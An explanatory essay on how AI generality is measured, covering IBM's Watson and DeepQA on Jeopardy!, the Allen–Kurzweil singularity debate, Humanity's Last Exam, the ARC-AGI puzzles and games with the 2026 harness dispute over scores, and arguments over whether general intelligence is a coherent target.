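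A *Jeopardy!* board has 30 clues in six categories. Three contestants compete to press a buzzer, and whoever gets in first may answer. A wrong answer costs money, so players need to judge whether they know the answer before they press, usually within about three seconds. (They must also phrase the answer as a question, which is trivial for a computer.)

Jeopardy! clues covered too many subjects for IBM to build a database for each kind of answer. In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. The 200 most common types covered less than half of the sample. IBM's machine, Watson, could answer fewer than 2% of clues by database lookup alone.

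Players must also break many clues into parts. For one clue, they had to name the northernmost of the four countries without US diplomatic relations. This meant first working out which countries those were (at the time, Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) and then comparing their locations. In the category "Rhyme Time", the answer to a clue about where Pelé stores his ball was "soccer locker".

IBM already had a question-answering system called PIQUANT, which four people had developed over six years and which ranked among the best in research competitions. After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13% of *Jeopardy!* clues right. Its confidence scores were also unreliable, and it was right less than half the time even on the few clues where they were highest.

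Confidence matters because a player doesn't have to answer every clue. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40 clues right if they answered all 100. If the first system's confidence scores perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it can answer 50 clues and get 40 right, which is 80%. The second system's confidence scores are no better than chance, so it will be right about 40% of the time however few clues it answers. IBM therefore tracked both the share of clues a player answers and the share of those answers that are right.

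| Player or system | Share of clues answered | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, answering everything | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, its most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| Typical winner of a *Jeopardy!* game | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during his 74-game winning streak in 2004 | 62% | 92% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |

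The human and machine rows are not quite comparable. Jennings could answer only when he beat two other people to the buzzer, so he probably knew the answers to far more than 62% of the clues. Watson's figures come from laboratory tests in which it had no opponents.

### One clue through DeepQA

IBM called the software behind Watson DeepQA. It combined more than 100 techniques for analysing language, finding possible answers and weighing evidence. One of the clues in *Building Watson* reads "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the answer is Richard Nixon. DeepQA handles such a clue in these stages:

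1. **Question analysis.** The software works out the grammar of the clue and finds the part that the answer would replace, here "He". It looks for a word that names the type of answer. About 12% of clues, including this one, have no such word, so the type has to come from context. It also checks whether the clue is a puzzle or needs splitting into parts.
2. **Candidate answers.** Several search engines go through a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and the software extracts several hundred possible answers from the results. Nixon has to be among them, because no later stage can add him. The correct answer was in the top 250 for about 85% of clues.
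3. **Filtering.** Quick tests, such as whether a candidate is the right type of thing, reduce the list to about 100. Gerald Ford, the president who issued the pardon, is as much a "he" as Nixon, so a test of type can't separate them.
4. **Evidence scoring.** The software searches again with each candidate's name added to the words of the clue, and finds passages such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scoring programs then assess the evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, and another looks for long matching stretches, such as the date. Both rate Ford about as highly as Nixon, since the sentence contains both names. A third compares who did what to whom. The clue asks for the person who received the pardon, and in the passage that is Nixon, so he scores higher.
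5. **Merging.** The software combines the scores of different names for the same answer, as it would for "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe".
6. **Ranking and confidence.** A statistical model, trained on old clues with known answers, weighs all the scores. It puts the candidates in order and estimates the probability that the top one is right.
7. **The buzzer.** Watson presses if that probability is high enough, given the state of the game.

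Other scoring programs compared dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and comparing dates eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border, an ordinary search favoured Bolivia, because a border dispute between the two countries was often in the news. Geographical evidence and more reliable sources moved Argentina ahead.

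No single technique accounted for most of Watson's success. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years to find out which combinations worked. Early versions took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. The team cut this to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 processor cores. By 2010 Watson was winning 64% of practice games against former contestants. Its progress had begun to slow because the remaining errors were either very hard to fix or specific to a few clues.

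### The match in February 2011

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful contestants, in two games broadcast over three days. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Watson won the first game easily. Moore (2011), in *Computer crushes the competition on 'Jeopardy!'*, reported totals of $35,734 for Watson, $10,400 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings. (IBM's history has Watson entering the second game level with Rutter, which cannot be right if those totals are.)

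In the second round of that game, Jennings and Rutter managed only five correct responses between them. They may have known more answers, because when all three players know an answer, the fastest one gets the money, and the totals don't record how often the two men knew an answer but were too slow to the buzzer. Watson had to finish its calculations while the host was still reading the clue, which gave it about three seconds on average. Once it had an answer, it only had to press the buzzer promptly, which a machine can do more consistently than a person. Some machine-learning specialists complained about this at the time, and one put Watson's actual recall of trivia between that of ordinary people and champions.

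Money totals also depend on betting. A few clues allow or require players to bet their winnings, and IBM built separate statistical models to choose Watson's bets. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues warned that one or two games would be too few to measure how well the system answered questions. Their tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues are better evidence of how well it did so, and Watson's performance on them was in the range of typical winners.

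Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. In the category US cities, contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. The correct answer was Chicago. Watson gave the absurd answer "What is Toronto?????", but it had rightly assigned that answer low confidence, which the question marks signalled. It would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but every player must bet and respond on the final one.

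A person would have ruled out Toronto because it is in Canada. DeepQA treated a category as one piece of evidence among many because *Jeopardy!* categories are often jokes (clues about ballet appeared under "tutu much"), and a system that always took them literally would have made other mistakes. The clue also required Watson to connect facts about two airports, and each extra step gave it another chance to make an error.

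The win impressed specialists as well as viewers. Richard Doherty, an industry analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson's Impact*, called Watson the most significant breakthrough of the century. Lillian Lee, who studies language processing at Cornell University, thought it an extraordinary achievement. She said critics couldn't dismiss it as brute force, as some had dismissed Deep Blue, because Watson had used machine learning to estimate how reliable its answers were. Ferrucci said the breakthrough was in how his team had combined existing methods, and that "we have only scratched the surface" of understanding language.

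"Levels of AGI" rates Watson as Competent, level with the median skilled adult. That looks too low for *Jeopardy!*, where Watson beat the two best players available. The rating is more plausible for answering factual questions in general, because a careful person with a search engine and ten minutes would have been much harder to beat.

### What the format left out

Before anyone tries to answer a quiz clue, its writer has chosen the problem, made sure that it has one answer, and put everything needed to identify that answer into a sentence or two. Someone investigating why a factory's output has dropped has to start by deciding what to ask.

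Watson also didn't need to find out anything new. It was not connected to the internet, and in IBM's first experiment the stored documents contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues. If the evidence for an answer was weak, Watson could decline to press the buzzer, but it couldn't ask a follow-up question, run a test or wait for more information. Nobody had to act on its answers either, and the game continued once the host had said whether Watson was right.

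IBM and the television show's producers agreed to leave out of the contest any clues that depended on a picture or a recording, or that the host had to explain aloud. Some of the skills the contest still tested had little use elsewhere. Scientific American gave the example of clues that join two answers, where Watson could quickly combine a moonwalking singer with a southern place name to get "Michael Jackson Mississippi".

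Still, DeepQA was easier to adapt than Deep Blue's chess chips. In 2008, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tried it on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running research competition with plainer questions than Jeopardy! DeepQA got about 35% right without changes. The researchers then spent a few weeks adding components made for that competition and retraining the ranking model on its questions, which raised the score above 60%. The two older systems that had supplied components both scored below 50%.

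When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, the unadapted system scored 51%. Two years of work aimed mainly at *Jeopardy!* had therefore also improved its answers to another kind of question, whereas AlphaZero's training in chess did not improve its Go. But both tasks required short factual answers contained in a body of text, and people still needed several weeks of work to get the best results on the second task.

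### From the quiz to the clinic

Medicine seemed a natural next step, because doctors cannot keep up with everything that researchers publish. Soon after the match, IBM was working with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, and Columbia University Medical Center to adapt Watson. According to Communications of the ACM, the aim was to help doctors and nurses find information in textbooks, past cases and recent journals, and the first products were expected within two years. In February 2013 IBM announced Watson's first commercial application, with the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It would help decide whether proposed lung cancer treatments were appropriate.

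Looking up a fact in a journal is fairly similar to what Watson did on Jeopardy!, but recommending a treatment is a different task. DeepQA's ranking model learned from thousands of old clues, each with one accepted answer. Cancer care has no comparable set of accepted answers, because two good oncologists may treat the same patient differently, and it can take years to find out whether either was right.

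Agreement with doctors is an obvious substitute, but it is hard to interpret. A system trained on one hospital's decisions may agree with that hospital's doctors because it has learned their habits, and may disagree with doctors elsewhere who have different drugs available or follow different guidelines. To find out whether patients live longer with the system's advice, researchers would instead have to compare patients treated with and without it.

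A quiz clue is also complete, whereas a patient's record may be spread across handwritten notes, scans and laboratory results, with some of it missing or out of date. A program that ranks evidence well can still give bad advice if nobody has recorded that the patient has kidney disease, and a better ranking algorithm wouldn't fix that. Ferrucci recognised part of the problem in 2011, when he said that for the approach to work beyond one field, the system would have to learn from its failures and acquire knowledge from its users that it couldn't easily extract from text.

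Even an accurate system can fail commercially. A hospital has to pay to connect the system to its records and keep it up to date, and gains little if the advice usually matches what its specialists would have done anyway. IBM eventually sold its Watson Health business. The sale is evidence about what the business was worth to IBM, but it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from DeepQA's methods, from poor data or from the cost of selling to hospitals.

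Watson's commercial success is equally hard to interpret. IBM claims that roughly 70% of the world's financial institutions use Watson, and mentions a customer that used Watson's computer vision services to estimate water use from satellite and aerial images. But DeepQA worked on text, and the quiz had excluded pictures. "Watson" had become a brand name for a range of products, so we can learn little about the system that won the quiz from the number of customers.

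### Allen and Kurzweil on the date of human-level AI

In October 2011, eight months after the match, Watson became evidence in an argument about when machines would equal people. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would surpass human abilities and the future would become impossible to foresee. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disagreed in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They thought the singularity might come one day but would be "a very long time coming".

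Kurzweil based his forecast on what he called the Law of Accelerating Returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves replied that this was an observation about the past, and that such laws "work until they don't". They also argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI would need much better software. They believed nobody could write that software without first understanding human cognition scientifically.

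AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises the rest of the argument, in which researchers could work out how the brain functions, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would slow all three routes, because scientists need increasingly specialised knowledge to make progress as they study a natural system more deeply. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, they argued, and in an analogy quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight without knowledge of how the parts work together.

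Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he parodied. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his main arguments. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas very well although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Individual technologies reach their limits, as vacuum tubes did, but in his view an approaching limit pushes researchers towards a replacement, and the overall trend continues.

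On complexity, Kurzweil replied that the brain has around 100 trillion connections, but its design has to fit in the genome, which he estimated holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. The design must therefore repeat a fairly small number of patterns many times. Most of the remaining information in an adult brain comes from experience, and an AI system can learn from experience too. Kurzweil also denied wanting to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He expected studies of the brain to suggest methods that AI researchers could use, and noted that much of AI had progressed without significant insight from such studies.

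Watson provided evidence for both sides. Ferrucci's team had beaten the best players at a task that seemed to require understanding, without any theory of how people answer questions, and this counted against Allen's claim about software. But about 20 researchers had spent three years combining more than 100 techniques for one quiz, and their progress had slowed as the remaining problems became more specialised, which looks a lot like a complexity brake.

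By 2014 Kurzweil was working at Google, and in a Guardian interview excerpted by Slashdot he too criticized Watson, calling it "a pretty weak reader on each page" that made up for this by reading 200 million pages. He wanted to build a system that understood the implications of a text and could read tens of billions of pages.

The claim that advanced software requires a scientific understanding of cognition first has held up worst. The people who built today's language models did not first work out how humans understand or produce language. Neuroscience may progress as slowly as Allen and Greaves expected without slowing AI much. They did consider building intelligence from scratch, but gave little reason to think it would take so long. AI Impacts criticized the whole essay on these grounds, noting that slow progress and a long way to go don't imply that researchers will miss a particular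 date.

Kurzweil's point about design and learning looks better, because the program that defines a language model is short compared with what the model absorbs from its training data. His argument from the genome was weaker than he suggested. The genome limits the length of the design, but a short design can still be hard to find, just as a short password can be very hard to guess. He was also too hopeful about brain research as a source of methods. The neural networks in language models are loosely inspired by biology, but most of their recent improvement came from more text, more computing power and better training.

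Allen and Greaves were right that major advances arrive irregularly and unpredictably. They treated this as a reason to expect a long wait, but an unpredictable advance can also come early. The central disagreement is still open, because it concerns machines that surpass people in general and 2045 is nearly two decades away. The result of a quiz in 2011 could not have settled it.

### Humanity's Last Exam

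Humanity's Last Exam is a modern expert quiz for AI models, with much harder questions than television would allow. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on it in early 2025. That score is a baseline for measuring later progress and doesn't show what current models can do. The paper "Humanity's Last Exam" cautions that a high score alone would not show that a system can do research or that it is AGI.

An answer key is harder to trust when the questions are more difficult. Anyone can check a *Jeopardy!* answer in an encyclopedia, but perhaps only a few dozen people can check the answer to a highly specialised research question, and they may disagree. People have disputed some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. A wrong answer in the key penalises a model that answers correctly and rewards one that makes the same mistake as the question's author. These errors matter most for high scores. If 5% of the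 key were wrong, a model that got every question right would score about 95%, and one that scored higher would be matching some of the errors.

The exam has the same basic limits as the television quiz, because somebody has chosen each question and settled on its answer in advance. A chemist who answers a very hard question about a known reaction has shown deep knowledge, but may still be poor at choosing which reaction to study next or noticing that an instrument is faulty. AI systems that carry out research have to do at least some of that work.

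The systems that take these quizzes have changed more than the quizzes themselves. IBM built Watson specifically to answer the short factual questions on *Jeopardy!*, whereas a language model's skill at quizzes is a by-product of training on a wide range of text. The same model can also explain its answer to a child or write a program to check it. People had to guess from Watson's quiz victory what a later product might do for a hospital, but they can test a language model directly on the hospital's paperwork.

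In one respect, a quiz score is harder to interpret for a language model than for Watson, because, as in the bar exam example, even the developer may not know which questions were new to the model. IBM's team knew which clues were new to Watson because they had chosen the clues for training it and kept others back for testing.

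## Unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC-AGI tests of general problem-solving

Testers who don't know what a model saw in training can give it newly invented tasks. François Chollet published the first ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) puzzles for this purpose in 2019, and the name gained "AGI" later. The puzzles require almost no outside knowledge, so a model gains little from having read a great deal. Judging how well such puzzles measure generality requires a definition of generality, and researchers have proposed two that are precise enough to write as formulas.

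### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In 2007, as Chollet recounts, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent here is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is anything that responds with new observations and rewards. A maze with a prize at the end qualifies, and so does a chess opponent. Their measure adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

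Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- E is the set of all the environments, and μ is one of them.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
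- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there are only two environments. The simple one takes 3 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/8, or 0.125. The complex one takes 10 bits and has a weight of 1/1024, or about 0.001. Agent A collects 0.9 of the reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one, so its total is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125. Agent B collects 0.5 of the reward in the simple environment and all of it in the complex one, so its total is 0.0625 + 0.001 = 0.0635. Agent A scores much higher despite failing in the complex environment, because a perfect result there adds less to the total than one extra percentage point in the simple one.

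A program that simulates chess would need at least hundreds of bits, so the formula gives almost no credit for mastering chess alone. But complex environments far outnumber simple ones, and together they keep some weight. An agent can earn that part of the score only by doing well in a vast number of them, so the formula rewards breadth. The weights also keep the infinite sum from growing without limit.

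Nobody can use this measure as a test. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, point out that it relies on the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment, which no procedure can compute in general. This complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, so two testers could rank the same agents differently.

### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skill

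Legg and Hutter's agent begins without knowing which environment it is in and has to learn as it goes, but their formula counts only the reward. It doesn't adjust for how much knowledge the designers built in beforehand. Chollet thought this adjustment essential, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. A much simplified version of his formula is:

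intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty" here means how much the task differs from anything the system has encountered before. If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. A program that already plays a very similar game gets less credit because it has less to learn. AlphaZero's 44 million practice games would greatly lower its rating.

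This definition is also hard to use. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object that Chollet's framework has no quantitative measure of difficulty. They propose an index. It compares the program that solves a new task with the programs in a system's training set, but works only for tasks that can be written in a special programming language. Chollet instead built a test that roughly equalises the denominator of the fraction. ARC assumes only the kind of knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted, and gives the solver a few examples.

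### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of coloured grids of at most 30 by 30 cells. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically has two to six examples, each showing an input grid and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then draw the output for a new input.

In a simple puzzle, the first input might contain three shapes scattered over a black background, and its output only the red one, at the bottom of the grid. A solver could guess that the rule is to keep red shapes, but in the second example a blue shape remains and a red one disappears. Both examples fit the rule of keeping the largest shape and dropping it to the bottom. The solver must apply this rule to a new grid and get every cell right. The next puzzle has another rule, so remembering this one doesn't help much.

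The 1,729 people Solim LeGris and colleagues tested in 2024 solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average, though nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. Language models did badly for years. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% when it used much more computing power. By November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed several models at 98.5%.

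A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a general system, however. The technology company Cognizant reports that a very small network, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, solved about 76% of the public evaluation set. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics chip. The engineers designed the network around the two-dimensional layout of the grids and trained it on many altered copies of the example puzzles. In Chollet's terms, they supplied both prior knowledge and experience. The resulting system is too narrow to do unrelated tasks such as translation, even though the test was meant to reveal generality.

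ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but leaves out puzzles that a program can solve by trying huge numbers of simple transformations. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that depends on context. For instance, a small key in one corner may show that shapes with one hole should turn red and shapes with two holes blue. The solver must recognize the key as a set of instructions and follow it elsewhere in the grid. At least two of ARC Prize's human testers solved each puzzle without training, in two attempts or fewer.

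The leading models scored about 3% in May 2025. In a public competition that ended that November, 1,455 teams tried to do better with limited computing power, and the best entry scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. By July 2026 the top models had scored above 90%. Cognizant's specialised network scored about 17%, so the broad systems were much better at the puzzles that were harder to prepare for.

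### The games of ARC-AGI-3

In the grid puzzles, the solver receives all the information at once. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* calls this a test of passive intelligence. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, instead consists of interactive games without instructions. The player sees a grid and can take a few actions, but doesn't know what they do, what the shapes represent or how to win.

One of these games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press a few keys to find out which shape the keys move, then work out which other shapes are dangerous, guess what counts as reaching the end, and plan a route. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* divides this process into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. Each game has several levels, so what a player learns on the first may help on the next.

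ARC-AGI-3 differs from chess in that its games are meant to be new to the system playing them. The developers of a chess program know the game in advance and can let the program practise as long as they like. If a developer trained a system for months on tu93, its score on tu93 would be about as informative as a chess rating. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps some games unpublished. It reports results mainly on a "Semi-Private" set, which the public can't play but which does pass through AI companies' servers during testing.

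About 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, played the games before the launch. ARC Prize paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on both whether it finishes and how efficiently it plays, because a program could reach the exit through thousands of random moves without understanding much about the game.

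ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to people collectively. A typical player did not complete them all, and players who failed a level don't affect its baseline. An AI model that solves nearly every game has therefore done something that an average member of the public probably could not.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
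| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Leading models | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Leading models | Over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
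| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Much of the progress came from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. While playing, it wrote itself notes in its own shorthand, recording for example that it was on turn 5, at position (24,20), empty-handed and facing west. It also wrote down sequences of planned changes to the game's mechanisms. In its best-known configuration, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

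That last result surprised the people who built the test, who had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need much more trial and error than a person. Instead, ARC Prize found that the leading models tend either to fail or, once they have figured out how a game works, to play it about as efficiently as people do.

Later ARC-AGI-3 scores were also either very high or very low. On ARC Prize's list, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon all scored between 97% and 100% in October and November 2026. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55%, despite scoring 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. Success at one kind of unfamiliar problem evidently doesn't always carry over to another. Some of the gap between the high and low scores may come from the harness, though, because the scores near 100% are much closer to Astra's Provider Adapter result than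 to its Standard one.

### The harness dispute

A model usually plays ARC-AGI-3 through a long series of separate requests, and the harness determines what information carries over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness passes on only the notes the model has written. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses "compaction", which summarises a long history so that it still fits in the model's context window.

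The dispute began before Astra. In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better with two settings enabled, retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with both settings. The Decoder attributed Sol's official score of 7.8% to the harness discarding its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it tests every company's model in the same way, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. There was also some disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features available for Anthropic's models.

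ARC Prize then ran Astra on both harnesses and published both sets of results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in this harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run, which had better memory, also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. On the Standard harness, costs mostly rose as the effort setting fell, probably because a model that can't work out a game wastes many moves.

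OpenAI has the better argument about what its product can do. People keep their memories between moves, and any developer can use the same two features. The adapter contains no information about the games, whereas the harness that helped Gemini through *Pokémon Blue* read data directly from the game. But ARC Prize is right about comparisons between models, because a difference between two scores is hard to interpret if each company has supplied different software. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the same harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

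Results also change when a model runs with different software. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% with the official harness, cleared every level with one that Nvidia built. In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own code. For tu93, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize cautions that its human players had no such tools, so this measures a model and its tools together.

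### What OpenAI claimed and what ARC Prize would not

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. "Saturated" fits the Provider Adapter results, especially now that models from three companies have scored close to the maximum, but not Astra's Standard result, which is 37 points below the maximum. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim that covers only these games.

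ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that saturating the test would not prove that a system was AGI, because every game has fixed mechanics, a definite goal and a small, closed world. A person who starts a job at a hospital faces colleagues who disagree about the goal, and nobody tells them when they have achieved it.

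The refusal is reasonable, but it also shows how little a test named for AGI can establish about whether a system has it. The ARC tests measure how far models are from AGI only in the abilities that the designers have thought to test. Every time models catch up, the designers look for another gap, and they are now considering tests of open-ended invention. If they eventually fail to find a gap, that would be better evidence of AGI than any single score, although it would partly reflect how hard they had looked.

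Developers can also prepare a model for a type of unfamiliar task without seeing the test tasks. Once ARC-AGI-3 was public, a company could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and train a model on them. This isn't cheating, because the model would still have to work out each test game for itself, but the games would be more familiar than they were in March 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise from 0.5% came from such practice and how much from abilities that would help with other kinds of tasks.

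GPT-6.2 Astra's results hint that a model can master unfamiliar games without becoming a reliable assistant. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) says that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but was no better than GPT-6 Astra on an index of coding ability. It also reports complaints from users that the model interrupted long tasks with strange questions or repeated steps in a loop. This evidence is weak, because the complaints come from the model's first days and GPT-6 Astra had already left little room for improvement on the games.

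### A profile of ten abilities

Another approach is to test many known abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, does this with the ten-part scheme under which GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its ten abilities on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychology's leading classification of human mental abilities, and weights them equally.

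| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total roughly doubled in two years, but the gains were very uneven. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 points, while long-term memory storage stayed at 0 because neither model could permanently retain what it learned in a conversation. GPT-5 is well behind current systems, so the right-hand column shows what AI could do in 2025.

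ARC mainly tests on-the-spot reasoning, which is one row of this table. A system that solved every ARC puzzle and game would gain at most three points over GPT-5 from that row, and without lasting memory it would still fall far short of 100%. The harness dispute also concerns the memory rows, because notes, preserved reasoning and summaries substitute for a memory that the model itself lacks. They work well for a game that lasts a few hours, but someone who has done a job for ten years has learned far more than would fit into a summary.

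A weakness of the scheme is that it weights all ten abilities equally. A system that scores zero for long-term storage loses the same ten points as one that scores zero for speed, yet an employee who forgets everything overnight would struggle much more than one who works slowly. The profile of scores is therefore more useful than the total. Both the profile and the total cover only mental abilities that psychologists have found in people, and a system could have all ten without being able to run a laboratory.

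### Is generality a coherent target?

Some researchers think the general intelligence that all of these tests aim at doesn't exist. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even human intelligence isn't general. In their view, evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to their survival, and people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is great at chess only compared with other people, all of whom play badly by the standard of a cheap chess program.

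They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does well on some problems does worse on others. They conclude that definitions like Legg and Hutter's, which cover everything computable, describe something nobody can build, and that definitions modelled on humans are self-contradictory because humans are specialised, not general.

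Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything that can be computed, given enough time, memory and data, though nobody expects it to do well at everything at once. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

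They are right about the fraction, but it matters less than they suggest. Nearly all the problems the theorem covers are patternless, like predicting the next entry in a random list, and nobody wants them solved. The problems people want solved share many regularities: objects fall, causes precede effects, and documents are written for readers. A system can exploit these regularities across medicine, law and plumbing without any loss of performance that its users would notice.

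Majumdar (2026) makes a more careful objection in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that the claim that a system is general is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score the results, and what resources the system may use. Astra, for example, has no single score on ARC-AGI-3, because its two scores came from the same model playing the same games under different rules about memory.

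Majumdar also proves that a small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. Suppose the threshold is 95% and a system solves every puzzle except those that involve rotation. The system qualifies if 5% of the puzzles involve rotation, but not if 6% do. This is a good reason to distrust a yes-or-no label, but a weaker reason to doubt the system's broad ability, since its score has dropped by only one percentage point. The risk is greater when an opponent picks the tasks, as KataGo's adversary did, because every task may then be of a kind the system handles badly.

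No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI, even when a system examines itself. Similar limits apply to almost any question about what a computer program will do. Engineers still learn a good deal from testing software, but no general method can guarantee the right answer for every program.

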